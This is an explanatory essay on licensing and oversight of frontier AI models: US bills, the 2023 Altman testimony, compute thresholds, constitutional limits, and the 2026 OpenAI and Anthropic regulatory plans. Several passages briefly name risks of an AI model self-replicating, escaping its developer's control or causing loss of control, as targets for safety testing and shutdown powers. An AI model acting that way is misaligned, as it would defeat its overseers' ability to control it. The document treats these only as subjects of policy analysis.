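# Licensing and international oversight of frontier AI, and the objection that industry-designed rules exclude the people affected

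## What is the dispute about?

Frontier AI licensing would require a company to get official permission before building or releasing one of the most capable AI models. The permission might come from a national regulator or from a body that several countries run together. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed the idea to the US Senate in May 2023, and by December 2026 a bill to make it law was before Congress. Critics object that the leading AI companies would heavily influence such rules and benefit from them, and that nobody would consult the workers, communities and countries that bear the harms of AI.

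A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability that anyone has reached. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so laws usually identify these models by *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Thresholds are set at figures such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single operation. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second and running continuously, would take a little under four months to reach 10^26. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists.

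An *incumbent* is a company already established in a market. Here, the incumbents are the leading frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An *independent evaluator* is a body outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims. For example, before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own, according to Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023). *Affected communities* are groups that AI affects but that do not build it, such as workers, people judged by automated systems, and residents near data centres.

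### What counts as a licence

People use "licensing" loosely. Much of the confusion goes away if we ask whether someone can lawfully refuse permission before the company builds or releases the model.

Under a licensing system, an official may refuse a developer a licence, attach conditions to it or take it away, and going ahead without one breaks the law. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) argues for licensing requirements at three stages, when the hardware is assembled, when the model is trained and when it is released, because a thief could steal a dangerous model from a badly secured data centre before anyone had applied to release it.

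Registration is weaker than licensing. The developer must tell the government who it is and what it is building, and can be punished for failing to file, but it doesn't need approval to proceed. Mandatory disclosure requires more information but still gives officials no power to block development. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that centre on transparency, incident reports and safety frameworks (a company's published account of how it handles dangerous capabilities). A company required to publish a framework complies by publishing one, whatever its contents. Voluntary commitments impose no legal duty. In late September 2026 the heads of the frontier companies signed a White House accord on self-regulation which, as Austin noted in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), is only "morally binding".

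Adding an independent evaluator does not make any of these a licence, because an evaluator's finding stops a release only where the law makes it binding. The Alignment Research Center could tell OpenAI what it had found in GPT-4, but OpenAI decided what to do about it.

Some proposals fall near the line between licensing and other forms of oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that members of Congress were circulating at the start of December 2026. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which in their view formalises what the Trump administration was already doing. The SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would give the government power to block a dangerous model. All three could keep a model off the market, but they differ in what happens if the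 regulator fails to act because it is slow, short of staff or unsure. The model stays off the market if the law requires approval, but can be released if the law only gives a power to block.

### Spring 2023

The public argument started on 28 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for the pause to be public and verifiable. It also called for new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, to oversee and track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio.

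The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter dwelt on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and passed over harms already under way: the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's four listed authors, added in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Anyone who wants to license models above a threshold also has to define that threshold.

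Most of what Gebru and colleagues asked for concerns the duties of companies. They wanted people always to be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media. They also wanted organisations to be required to document and disclose their training data and model architecture, and builders to be accountable for what their products put out. They agreed with the letter that unelected tech leaders should not make the decisions, and added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley money should not make them either. They named five groups who "should have a say in this conversation": immigrants facing digital border controls, women forced to wear particular clothing, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers struggling with their bills. The statement contains no licence, agency or procedure for giving these groups a say,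 and it does not specify who should write the regulation.

Altman made a weaker request in writing than in person when he testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May. His written testimony suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capability, which Congress could have met with a register and no power of refusal. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman proposed full licensing, in which a new agency would license all work beyond a set level of capability and could withdraw a licence it had granted. He also asked for audits by outside experts and a set of safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape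 its developer's control.

Altman gave other senators more detail. He told Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest to write, though it would have to change over time, and that a threshold based on capability would be more accurate. Pressed for examples, he named a model that can manipulate what people believe and a model that can help create novel biological agents. He told Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, and not for the models of 2023. He told Peter Welch that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, not on start-ups and open-source projects.

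Even if Congress had enacted Altman's proposal exactly as he described it and enforced it well, most of what Gebru and colleagues complained of in the March statement would have remained. Whoever writes it, a licence that depends on whether a model can self-replicate or help create biological weapons does not affect a content moderator's working conditions or an illustrator's income.

The two texts sound surprisingly alike on participation. Altman wrote that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say" in its further development, in a passage defending OpenAI's practice of releasing models step by step so that people and institutions have time to adjust. He also proposed that the process for setting safety standards take input from "a broad range of experts and organizations". So hardly anybody in 2023 denied that affected people should have a say, but they disagreed, mostly without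 noticing it, about what that meant. For example, ChatGPT users who complain have some influence over the product but none over the conditions of OpenAI's licence.

Some speakers at the same hearing were suspicious of the companies' motives. Asked about the perils of a new agency, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who supported one, named regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation in its own favour. He worried about a regime that gives the appearance of action, achieves little, and burdens small firms so heavily that only big ones can comply. Senator Josh Hawley thought that agencies usually end up controlled by the businesses they are supposed to watch, and proposed letting people who suffer harm sue the companies instead. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, warned of rules that help "the big guys" to get bigger. But not every large company wanted a new agency. Christina Montgomery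 of IBM told senators that she did not think the technology needed its own regulator, and wanted rules for particular high-risk uses.

The witnesses that day were two company executives and one professor who had founded AI companies. A member of the Alphabet Workers Union sent a letter, which went into the file.

By January 2024, Smith could cite a joint framework from Blumenthal and Hawley that called for licensing advanced models, although Hawley had earlier doubted agencies. Altman moved the other way. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, recorded a Senate hearing of May 2025 at which Altman and three other executives urged a hands-off approach, and Fortune (2025) judged the testimony "worlds away" from that of 2023. The mood changed again in 2026, when companies published their own regulatory plans. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*,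 was glad to find the biggest of them "clamoring for regulation". The fact that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cooled on licensing within two years is hard to square with the view that it was simply a scheme to protect the company's lead, or that it was simply public spirit.

### Three claims inside one objection

Critics tend to make the exclusion objection in one breath. It contains three claims, and each could be true or false whatever happens to the others:

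- The companies write the rules.
- The rules favour the companies.
- The people affected have no say.

The claim that companies write the rules is about authorship, so the evidence lies in who drafted the text, who advised the drafters and who went to work for the regulator. The claim is plainly true of a standards body that companies set up and fund themselves, like the one OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were building in October 2026, according to Austin. It needs more evidence when the rules come from a public agency. In 2023, Senator Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to administer the new rules, and Altman offered to send him some names, which is a small hint of how companies might come to write an agency's rules. Offering names does not amount to controlling an agency, but a government short of expertise might well accept the offer.

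Whether the rules favour the companies depends on what compliance costs, who can afford it, and who is still in the market five years later. Knowing who wrote the rules doesn't settle the question. A company might draft a rule that falls mainly on itself, as Altman told Welch it should. Officials working without industry influence could still write a rule so complicated that only a firm with a large legal department could follow it. Smith, who favours licensing, likewise warns that sprawling requirements could lock in a handful of powerful companies.

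The claim that affected people have no say concerns a different group of people, and it can be true even if the other two claims are false. Suppose a government bars its officials from any contact with AI companies and has scientists at a national laboratory draft the rules. The scientists write a licence whose tests and fees fall only on the three largest developers, and smaller rivals gain ground, as intended. The tests cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. Nobody asked a woman who filters violent material for one of the three developers what the licence should cover. It contains nothing about her work, and she has no way to challenge it. The companies did not write this rule and lost money because of it, but she had no more say in it than if they had written it themselves.

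Real governments rarely keep companies as distant as in the invented case, but officials can still exclude the public on their own. Austin criticizes the White House as much as the laboratories for what happened in the autumn of 2026, because the administration decided which kinds of self-regulation to permit and which to threaten, without legislation or a public vote. This is a less clear example of officials excluding the public than the invented case, since the companies signed the accord and may have gained some protection from antitrust law by doing so.

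Companies could also write much of a rule while the people affected still have a say in it. For example, a regulator could start from a company's draft, publish it, hold hearings where moderators and artists testify, and remove any provisions that the testimony persuades it to reject.

A reform aimed at one of these complaints can therefore leave the others unresolved. Barring company staff from drafting the rules addresses the complaint about who writes them, and exempting small developers at least partly addresses the advantage to incumbents. Even if a government did both, the woman who filters violent material could still have no forum in which to speak.

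## How would a licence to build or release a frontier model work?

A licensing scheme for frontier models has to specify what needs permission, which models it covers, what a developer must show, who judges the application, and what happens if the decision is late or wrong. A July 2023 paper by 24 researchers and a framework released that September by two US senators cover many of these choices.

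### The designs of 2023

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, wanted governments to organise the writing of safety standards, make developers register and report, and ensure that developers follow the standards. They described increasingly strict forms of enforcement, starting with voluntary certification, then a regulator that can investigate and fine developers after a breach, then licensing. They would require licences only for the riskiest activities, where the evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other methods look inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive.

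Eight of the 24 authors gave an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere For AI, the research arm of a smaller developer. A ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came mainly from universities and think tanks, and nobody listed a trade union or a consumer group. People who worked at or with the leading companies therefore helped to write an early and detailed design for licensing them. This gives only modest support to the complaint that companies write the rules, because a research paper is not binding. The authors also recommended protections against capture, including a waiting period before regulators can take industry jobs, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, and consumer representatives to help write the safety standards.

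Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a broader framework on 8 September 2023. Under the text from Blumenthal's office, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body would also report on AI's effects on employment and keep a public database of models and incidents. Separately, people could sue when an AI system violated their privacy or civil rights. Someone misidentified by a facial-recognition system would therefore have gained a good deal from the framework, but the text gave that person no part in deciding who gets a licence.

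Blumenthal hoped to finish a detailed bill by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023). On 29 September 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days. Developers who had used more than 10^26 FLOPs to train a model would have to take part, as Nextgov reported in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Under the U.S. Senate text, no one could deploy such a model without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

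A facial-recognition system would fall far below that threshold. The 2025 bill also requires developers only to take part in testing and hand over information, not to satisfy an official that the model is safe. A rival plan, which Senator Reed's office described in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, likewise covered only the very largest models, and only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks.

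Congress had not passed the 2025 bill by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

### What needs permission

A licence can apply to the release of a model, the training run, the data centre, the company, or the outside body that checks the company.

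Under a release licence, as with drug approval, the developer may offer the model widely only after showing that it meets the safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues saw gaps in this. The model could be stolen, a risk Smith also raised. Developers also use models internally and try them on paid testers before release, and a company might keep its best model to itself and sell only what the model produces. They therefore suggested adding a development licence, which could require secure systems, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each training run. American law has precedents for this. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they fly, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and submit to inspections.

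Smith used Microsoft and OpenAI to show how a chain of licences could work. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it.

A government could instead license the company, much as it licenses banks. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes a bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would have required dominant platforms, including those offering generative AI, to hold a licence to operate. The bill measured dominance by monthly users and annual sales, and would have required top executives to certify the company's compliance every year. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also prefers to regulate companies, because developers now alter their models almost weekly and "the model" may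 soon be too unstable to regulate. Regulating the company avoids disputes over whether each update counts as a new model. But a well-run, licensed company could still produce an unsafe model, so the regulator would probably still want conditions on each major release.

### Which models: a worked example

Suppose a developer plans a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and will train it on 25 trillion tokens of text (words or parts of words). A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token. About two of them run the text through the model, and about four work out how to correct it. The training compute is then

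6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOPs.

The model is well above a threshold of 10^25 but well below one of 10^26. Under the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the developer would have no obligations to the government at this stage.

Developers now usually follow this first stage with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes about six more. Together, these take 3.2 × 10^12 FLOPs per token for this model. If the developer generates 13 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them, reinforcement learning adds about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOPs. This brings the total to about 1.02 × 10^26, just over the higher threshold.

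Whether the law puts it over the threshold depends on the drafting. If the law counts the compute used for learning but not for writing attempts, the total is about 9.1 × 10^25 and the developer stays exempt. If both count, a developer who had no duty to apply when training began acquires one near the end, after spending most of the money. If the first developer had published the parameters, making this an *open-weight model* that anyone can download and run, a second company could do the reinforcement learning. A statute would have to specify whether the second company's total includes the first company's 6 × 10^25.

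Ball points out that many thresholds written before reinforcement learning became widespread would not have covered the new reasoning models, even though they were clearly at the frontier.

Even with perfect accounting, compute is only loosely related to danger. Better data and algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so over time more dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold. The threshold also covers large models that are harmless. Specialised systems can be dangerous even when they are small. Guha and colleagues cite a drug-discovery model that, in under six hours on a company's own server, produced 40,000 molecules that met its makers' threshold for toxicity, including the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately excluded such narrow systems from their definition of frontier AI and thought more targeted laws would suit them better.

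Anderljung and colleagues proposed compute only as a first way to identify models worth examining, and admitted that their own definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute. Using compute this way seems right. A regulator can use a compute threshold to decide which developers to call in, provided that somebody revises it often, but tests of the model are needed to determine whether it is dangerous.

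### What the developer must show

Those tests are *pre-release evaluations*, which look for dangerous capabilities before a developer releases a model. Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers test for these capabilities and for how well they can control the model, bring in outside experts, match safeguards to the risks they find, and repeat the assessment when new information turns up after release.

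Licensing is difficult because a regulator needs to know in advance what counts as a pass. Guha and colleagues compare this with car safety, where engineers design crash tests to imitate real collisions. Tests of a general-purpose model can't imitate a particular use in this way, because its developer doesn't know what people will do with it. The regulator also has to say how large a change to a licensed model requires a new application, since an update can remove a fault or introduce one. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) likewise found that approval modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would be a weak fit for frontier models, because the product is hard to define and the harms are so uncertain that nobody can put reliable probabilities on them.

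Smith conceded in January 2024 that the science of evaluation was "very much in its infancy", and that leading developers were still discovering after release what their models could do. Smith therefore favoured a licence with continuing duties. The developer would test the model at regular intervals during training and again before release, then monitor it in use. Requiring the tests would also give developers a reason to improve them.

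Repeated testing answers part of the objection because it gives more chances to find a dangerous capability, but a test may find nothing because it was a poor test. When the evidence is this weak, licensing decisions depend heavily on who has the burden of proof. The regulator can refuse almost any powerful model if the developer must prove safety, but will have to approve most of them if the regulator must prove danger.

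### Decisions, deadlines and appeals

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework gave licensing decisions to a new independent body, and the senators' 2025 bill gave testing to the Department of Energy. Smith saw a case for Energy, which has national laboratories, large computers and long experience of guarding nuclear secrets, and for the Department of Commerce, which in early 2024 was building expertise in testing AI. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Stanford HAI warns that a single new AI regulator might duplicate or contradict the agencies that already oversee AI in their own fields. Guha and colleagues note that the FDA, for example, had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024. The US government can therefore license AI products when it knows what they are for, but frontier models are harder to license because it usually doesn't know what they will be used for.

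The senators' framework had no deadline for a decision. Suppose a law gives the regulator 60 days and it misses the deadline. If that counts as refusal, an understaffed office can keep a safe model off the market without giving a reason. If it counts as approval, a dangerous model can be released before the review is finished, and developers have an incentive to overwhelm the regulator with paperwork. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering giving the government only a power to block models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That approach has the same weakness as automatic approval. A compromise would let the regulator extend the deadline once, with written reasons, after which the developer could ask a court to order a decision.

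If a developer breaks the rules, the regulator can fine it, name it publicly, or suspend or withdraw its licence. Anderljung and colleagues also mention barring individuals from running companies, as US securities law allows. Fines alone may be a weak deterrent, since a year of unlawful deployment would cost $365 million at the minimum rate in the 2025 bill, which a very large company might decide to pay. Under a House bill of July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A shutdown works only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after others have copied it, so control over these models depends almost entirely on the decision made before release.

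A developer that loses its licence will expect a hearing and then a chance to go to court. Other people usually get nothing comparable. Guha and colleagues mention what they call a rare exception. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a commercial reactor, members of the public can submit comments or take part in hearings. A frontier licence could copy this. For example, residents near a proposed data centre could comment on its licence application before the regulator decided. But this wouldn't help them much if the law allowed refusal only on grounds such as biological weapons, because objections about water and electricity would be outside the regulator's remit.

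### Objections about feasibility

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so a government would have to watch data centres to catch them. Such monitoring might work while training a frontier model takes an enormous cluster of chips, but the cost of any given capability keeps falling. Training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, could be trained for less than $1 million. As costs fall, the government has to watch smaller computers in more countries. They concluded that licensing would delay the problem by a few years at most.

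Supporters can accept nearly all of this. They mostly want to license the frontier, where few companies can afford to train a model and the data centres are hard to hide. Delaying the spread of these capabilities by a few years might be worthwhile. Ball, who does not favour a government licence, points out that attention to the frontier shows the state what many more people will soon be able to do. Others can use the time to prepare. Anderljung and colleagues, for instance, want DNA manufacturers to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The disagreement is then about how long the delay lasts and whether anyone uses it. Ball estimates that the cost of a given capability falls about tenfold within a year. If he is right, a licence would achieve little without a programme of defences alongside it.

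Kapoor and Narayanan also thought that licensing would make some risks worse by leaving the world dependent on a few models. A flaw in one model could expose thousands of products, and a job applicant might be rejected everywhere because every employer used the same system. They would rather have many academics, companies and nonprofits building and examining advanced models. More people examining the models may well find more flaws, but if a model can help someone make a pathogen, wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse it.

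Guha and colleagues argue that before a government licenses language models to prevent biological attacks, it should ask how much the models add to what an attacker can already find. In an appendix, they compared ChatGPT with Wikipedia and found that browsing Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers. They also recall a panic over synthetic biology in 2010 that faded when the predicted disasters did not happen. The model they tested was much weaker than those of 2026, but their question is still worth asking, because controls on laboratories or on suppliers of raw materials might prevent more attacks than a licence for models.

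They think the alternatives are difficult too. A disclosure law can require information that nobody is able to collect. A register can fill up with models that match the criteria but pose little risk, while developers of riskier ones evade it. Audits are more effective in their view, but they are expensive, and auditors have to stay independent of the companies they examine. Stanford HAI's shorter version of the work favours reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government supervision, because the government could then learn about risks and check companies' claims without a huge increase in staff. But officials would learn from incidents only after they happen, which is why someone worried about a single catastrophe would object to doing without a licence.

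### Constitutional and administrative law

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think a well-drafted licence would survive a challenge in American courts, but such a licence is hard to draft.

Under the First Amendment, courts are suspicious of any rule that makes people get permission before they speak or publish. Courts have not settled whether a model counts as speech. In a 1990s case about an encryption program, a federal appeals court declined to treat code written for a machine as speech. By analogy, Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not a model's parameters, which no human reads. They advise Congress to assume that the protection applies anyway. A licence would then need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify any refusal. The Constitution may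 therefore put at least part of the burden of proof on the government. The law could still make the developer supply the evidence, but a regulator that refused a licence only because it was uncertain about the risks might lose in court.

Safety tests create a further difficulty because they examine what a model writes, so a court might decide that they restrict speech because of its content. The government would then have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could do so for biological weapons. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, even though there was no proof that an attack was imminent. They suggest modelling a licence's tests on the companies' own safety frameworks, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, to show that the licence is narrow.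 This may be sound legal advice, but it would bring company-written standards into public law even without lobbying.

Congress would also have to pass a law. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency regulates a question of major economic or political importance, and since 2024 judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers. Mark and Scher find no existing agency with the authority to restrict the release of frontier models in general. A president who tried to create a licence by executive order would risk a lawsuit.

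Federal rulemaking is also slow. An ordinary rule of this importance can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and up to 90 more days in a second review. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Approval of the forms that collect information from companies can add more than 200 days. Mark and Scher fear that new models would make each rule outdated before it took effect, and they want Congress to exempt AI licensing from both White House review and the comment period.

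The comment period, however, is one of the few points when people outside the industry have a right to be heard. An agency in a hurry will still talk to developers, since it needs their models and data, but without a comment period it need not hear from anyone else. Congress could reduce the conflict between speed and public comment by letting a rule take effect at once and requiring the agency to take comments and reconsider the rule within a fixed time. Outsiders would be worse off than if they were heard beforehand, since companies will already have built their systems around the rule, but much better off than if the agency were simply exempt from taking comments.

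Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, mostly protects the licence holder. A regulator would normally have to give a company a hearing before withdrawing its licence. Courts have allowed officials to act before a hearing in emergencies, for example by seizing diseased food, and Mark and Scher expect courts to allow the same for a model that poses an imminent danger. They also advise against indefinite licences, because a company whose licence lapses has a weaker claim than one whose licence the government takes away.

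### Licensing private regulators instead

Ball would avoid much of this by having the government license the regulators. A public commission would authorise several private bodies, each with technical expertise and independence from the industry. Developers could apply to any of them for certification. Each body would write its own safety and security standards, audit its developers once a year, and withdraw certification from any that failed to comply. In return, a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers cause by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

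Joining would be voluntary, so this is not a licence for frontier models. An uncertified company could still release any model it liked, but it would risk being sued. Ball regards voluntary membership as a strength, because companies' choices would show whether the new system worked better than the old one. Competition between the private bodies should also keep costs down and encourage new methods, including using AI to test AI.

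Developers might all choose the most lenient private body. Ball would deter this with collective punishment. If the commission finds that a body has been negligent, it can revoke that body's authorisation, and every developer the body certified immediately loses its protection from lawsuits. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid a lax regulator. But this works only if the commission is willing to revoke an authorisation. If one body had certified the three largest developers, revocation would expose all three to lawsuits at once, and the commission might be reluctant to do that.

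Independence is also difficult when most of the experts work for the companies. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI developers, keeping people recently employed by those developers off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. The proposal draws heavily on a paper on regulatory markets by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, and Ball discloses that Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would cover. Some seats on the public commission would go to officials such as the head of the government's standards agency. Ball would ideally fill the others with people from outside government, such as academics and researchers.

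The protection from lawsuits would matter most to people who never joined the scheme. Suppose a fraudster uses a certified model to empty someone's bank account. The victim could sue the fraudster, if found, but usually not the developer. Ball makes serious criticisms of using the courts to govern AI, including that only about half the money awarded in such cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for people injured by vaccines. But Ball's proposal, unlike the vaccine programme, includes no payment to the people who are harmed.

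## What rules have the leading AI companies proposed?

Between 2 June and 14 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, each published a plan for regulating frontier models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of the three companies "basically agree on a rough regulatory framework", in which outsiders test frontier models before public release and the United States sets the terms. They do agree on those two points. Axios also reported that all three want a body that can limit access to models it finds too dangerous, but OpenAI's written plan would deny the government's testers that power.

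By the end of September the three companies were building a standards body with no government supervisor, and their executives had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give the main oversight role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models. Developers have so far worked with CAISI voluntarily. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and fund it. Once CAISI has enough expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to let it test those models before release. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, and then recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, publish CAISI's findings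 and explain how it had responded.

Congress would also set a deadline. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI could not refuse a release even if it met the deadline, so missing it would not amount to automatic approval. But the public would not have CAISI's report when the deadline passed, at least until CAISI finished it.

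Developers would also have to assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Each large developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to check that it was following the rules. Separately, assessors certified by CAISI would carry out periodic technical reviews. OpenAI wants these reviews to track recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development. It also wants them to cover powerful models that companies use internally, which a test before public release would miss.

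Under OpenAI's proposal, which it calls "reverse federalism", Congress would build on the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and then preempt, or override, state laws that deal with the same risks. States could still legislate on other matters, such as electricity, the environment and the protection of young people.

Khan (2026) reviewed OpenAI's plan provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in a paper that shares the plan's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan worries most about the order of events. Congress can preempt state law with a single vote, but there are no agreed tests for loss of control or recursive self-improvement and few qualified auditors, and both will take years to develop. If Congress preempted state law first, California's law, which is already in force, could disappear before a federal replacement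 was ready.

OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place". But Congress might consider the framework in place as soon as the bill passed, even if CAISI had not tested any models. A statute could address this by leaving state laws in force until CAISI had completed a certain number of evaluations.

Khan also thinks that a tester with no power to withhold permission is effectively a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its faults) with a duty to publish. Khan finds this workable for most risks and sees a respectable reason for it, which is to avoid giving a single government censor control over releases. It is much weaker against a catastrophe, because neither a published warning nor a later lawsuit undoes the damage. The deadline adds to this weakness, since the rule would constrain developers least when CAISI had the fewest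 people available. Khan would prefer a time-limited extension.

CAISI would develop its measurements with the companies and rely partly on data they supply. Khan points out that whoever defines the benchmark for recursive self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law based on the industry's benchmarks would be "in effect, an industry regime". The government can hardly do without the companies' expertise. Khan would accept their help but have CAISI publish its methods, get independent validation and keep the final say over the text. OpenAI's proposal also omits the public notice and comment that normally accompany binding federal rules. Khan also asks why, with only about five frontier developers, private auditors whom the developers choose and pay should do work that government staff could do.

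OpenAI's frontier risks do not include privacy, discrimination, fraud or job losses. Khan considers this narrowing of "safety" the most consequential choice in the document. The choice is defensible, because a catastrophe would be much worse than ordinary harms, but it is also convenient for a company that sells AI products, since rules on ordinary harms are the ones that cost it money every year.

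A month later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer defended the blueprint in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), without mentioning Khan's criticisms. Lehane argued that a patchwork of state laws would divert resources from safety, especially at small companies, and that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Lehane also wrote that CAISI could help prevent harm before it occurs, so that the country would depend less on accountability afterwards. CAISI could do this only if developers reliably took its advice.

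### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days after OpenAI's plan. The framework would apply to developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOPs to train and who each year either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example would pass the compute threshold during its first stage of training, well before reaching the 10^26 FLOPs in the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill. But a start-up that managed to train the same model on a research budget of $200 million would have no obligations until its revenue grew. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a capability-based threshold may eventually make sense.

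Covered developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. They would publish their results when they release a more capable model, and a report on their overall risks at least every six months. Each would also have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the company's most capable models, and publish an opinion, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions. It would also judge whether the company had good reasons for its redactions. Khan had noticed that the annual audit in OpenAI's plan would not cover redactions.

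A company might look for the most lenient evaluator, much as developers under Ball's scheme might all choose the most lenient private regulator. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that a shared industry fund or public money could pay them. It presents most of these measures as options.

Anthropic ultimately wants some way to "block or deter" models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but it leaves policymakers to choose the mechanism and says they could start with something lighter. In the version it describes, a government agency could act if a developer had not published the required documents or completed the evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation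 found a significant risk of catastrophe from models as the company had deployed them. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

Anthropic adds possible limits on the agency. The agency might have to sue the developer instead of issuing an order itself, with a faster procedure or temporary measures for imminent dangers. It might also have to treat equally capable models alike, and might have no right to act on its own assessment of risk.

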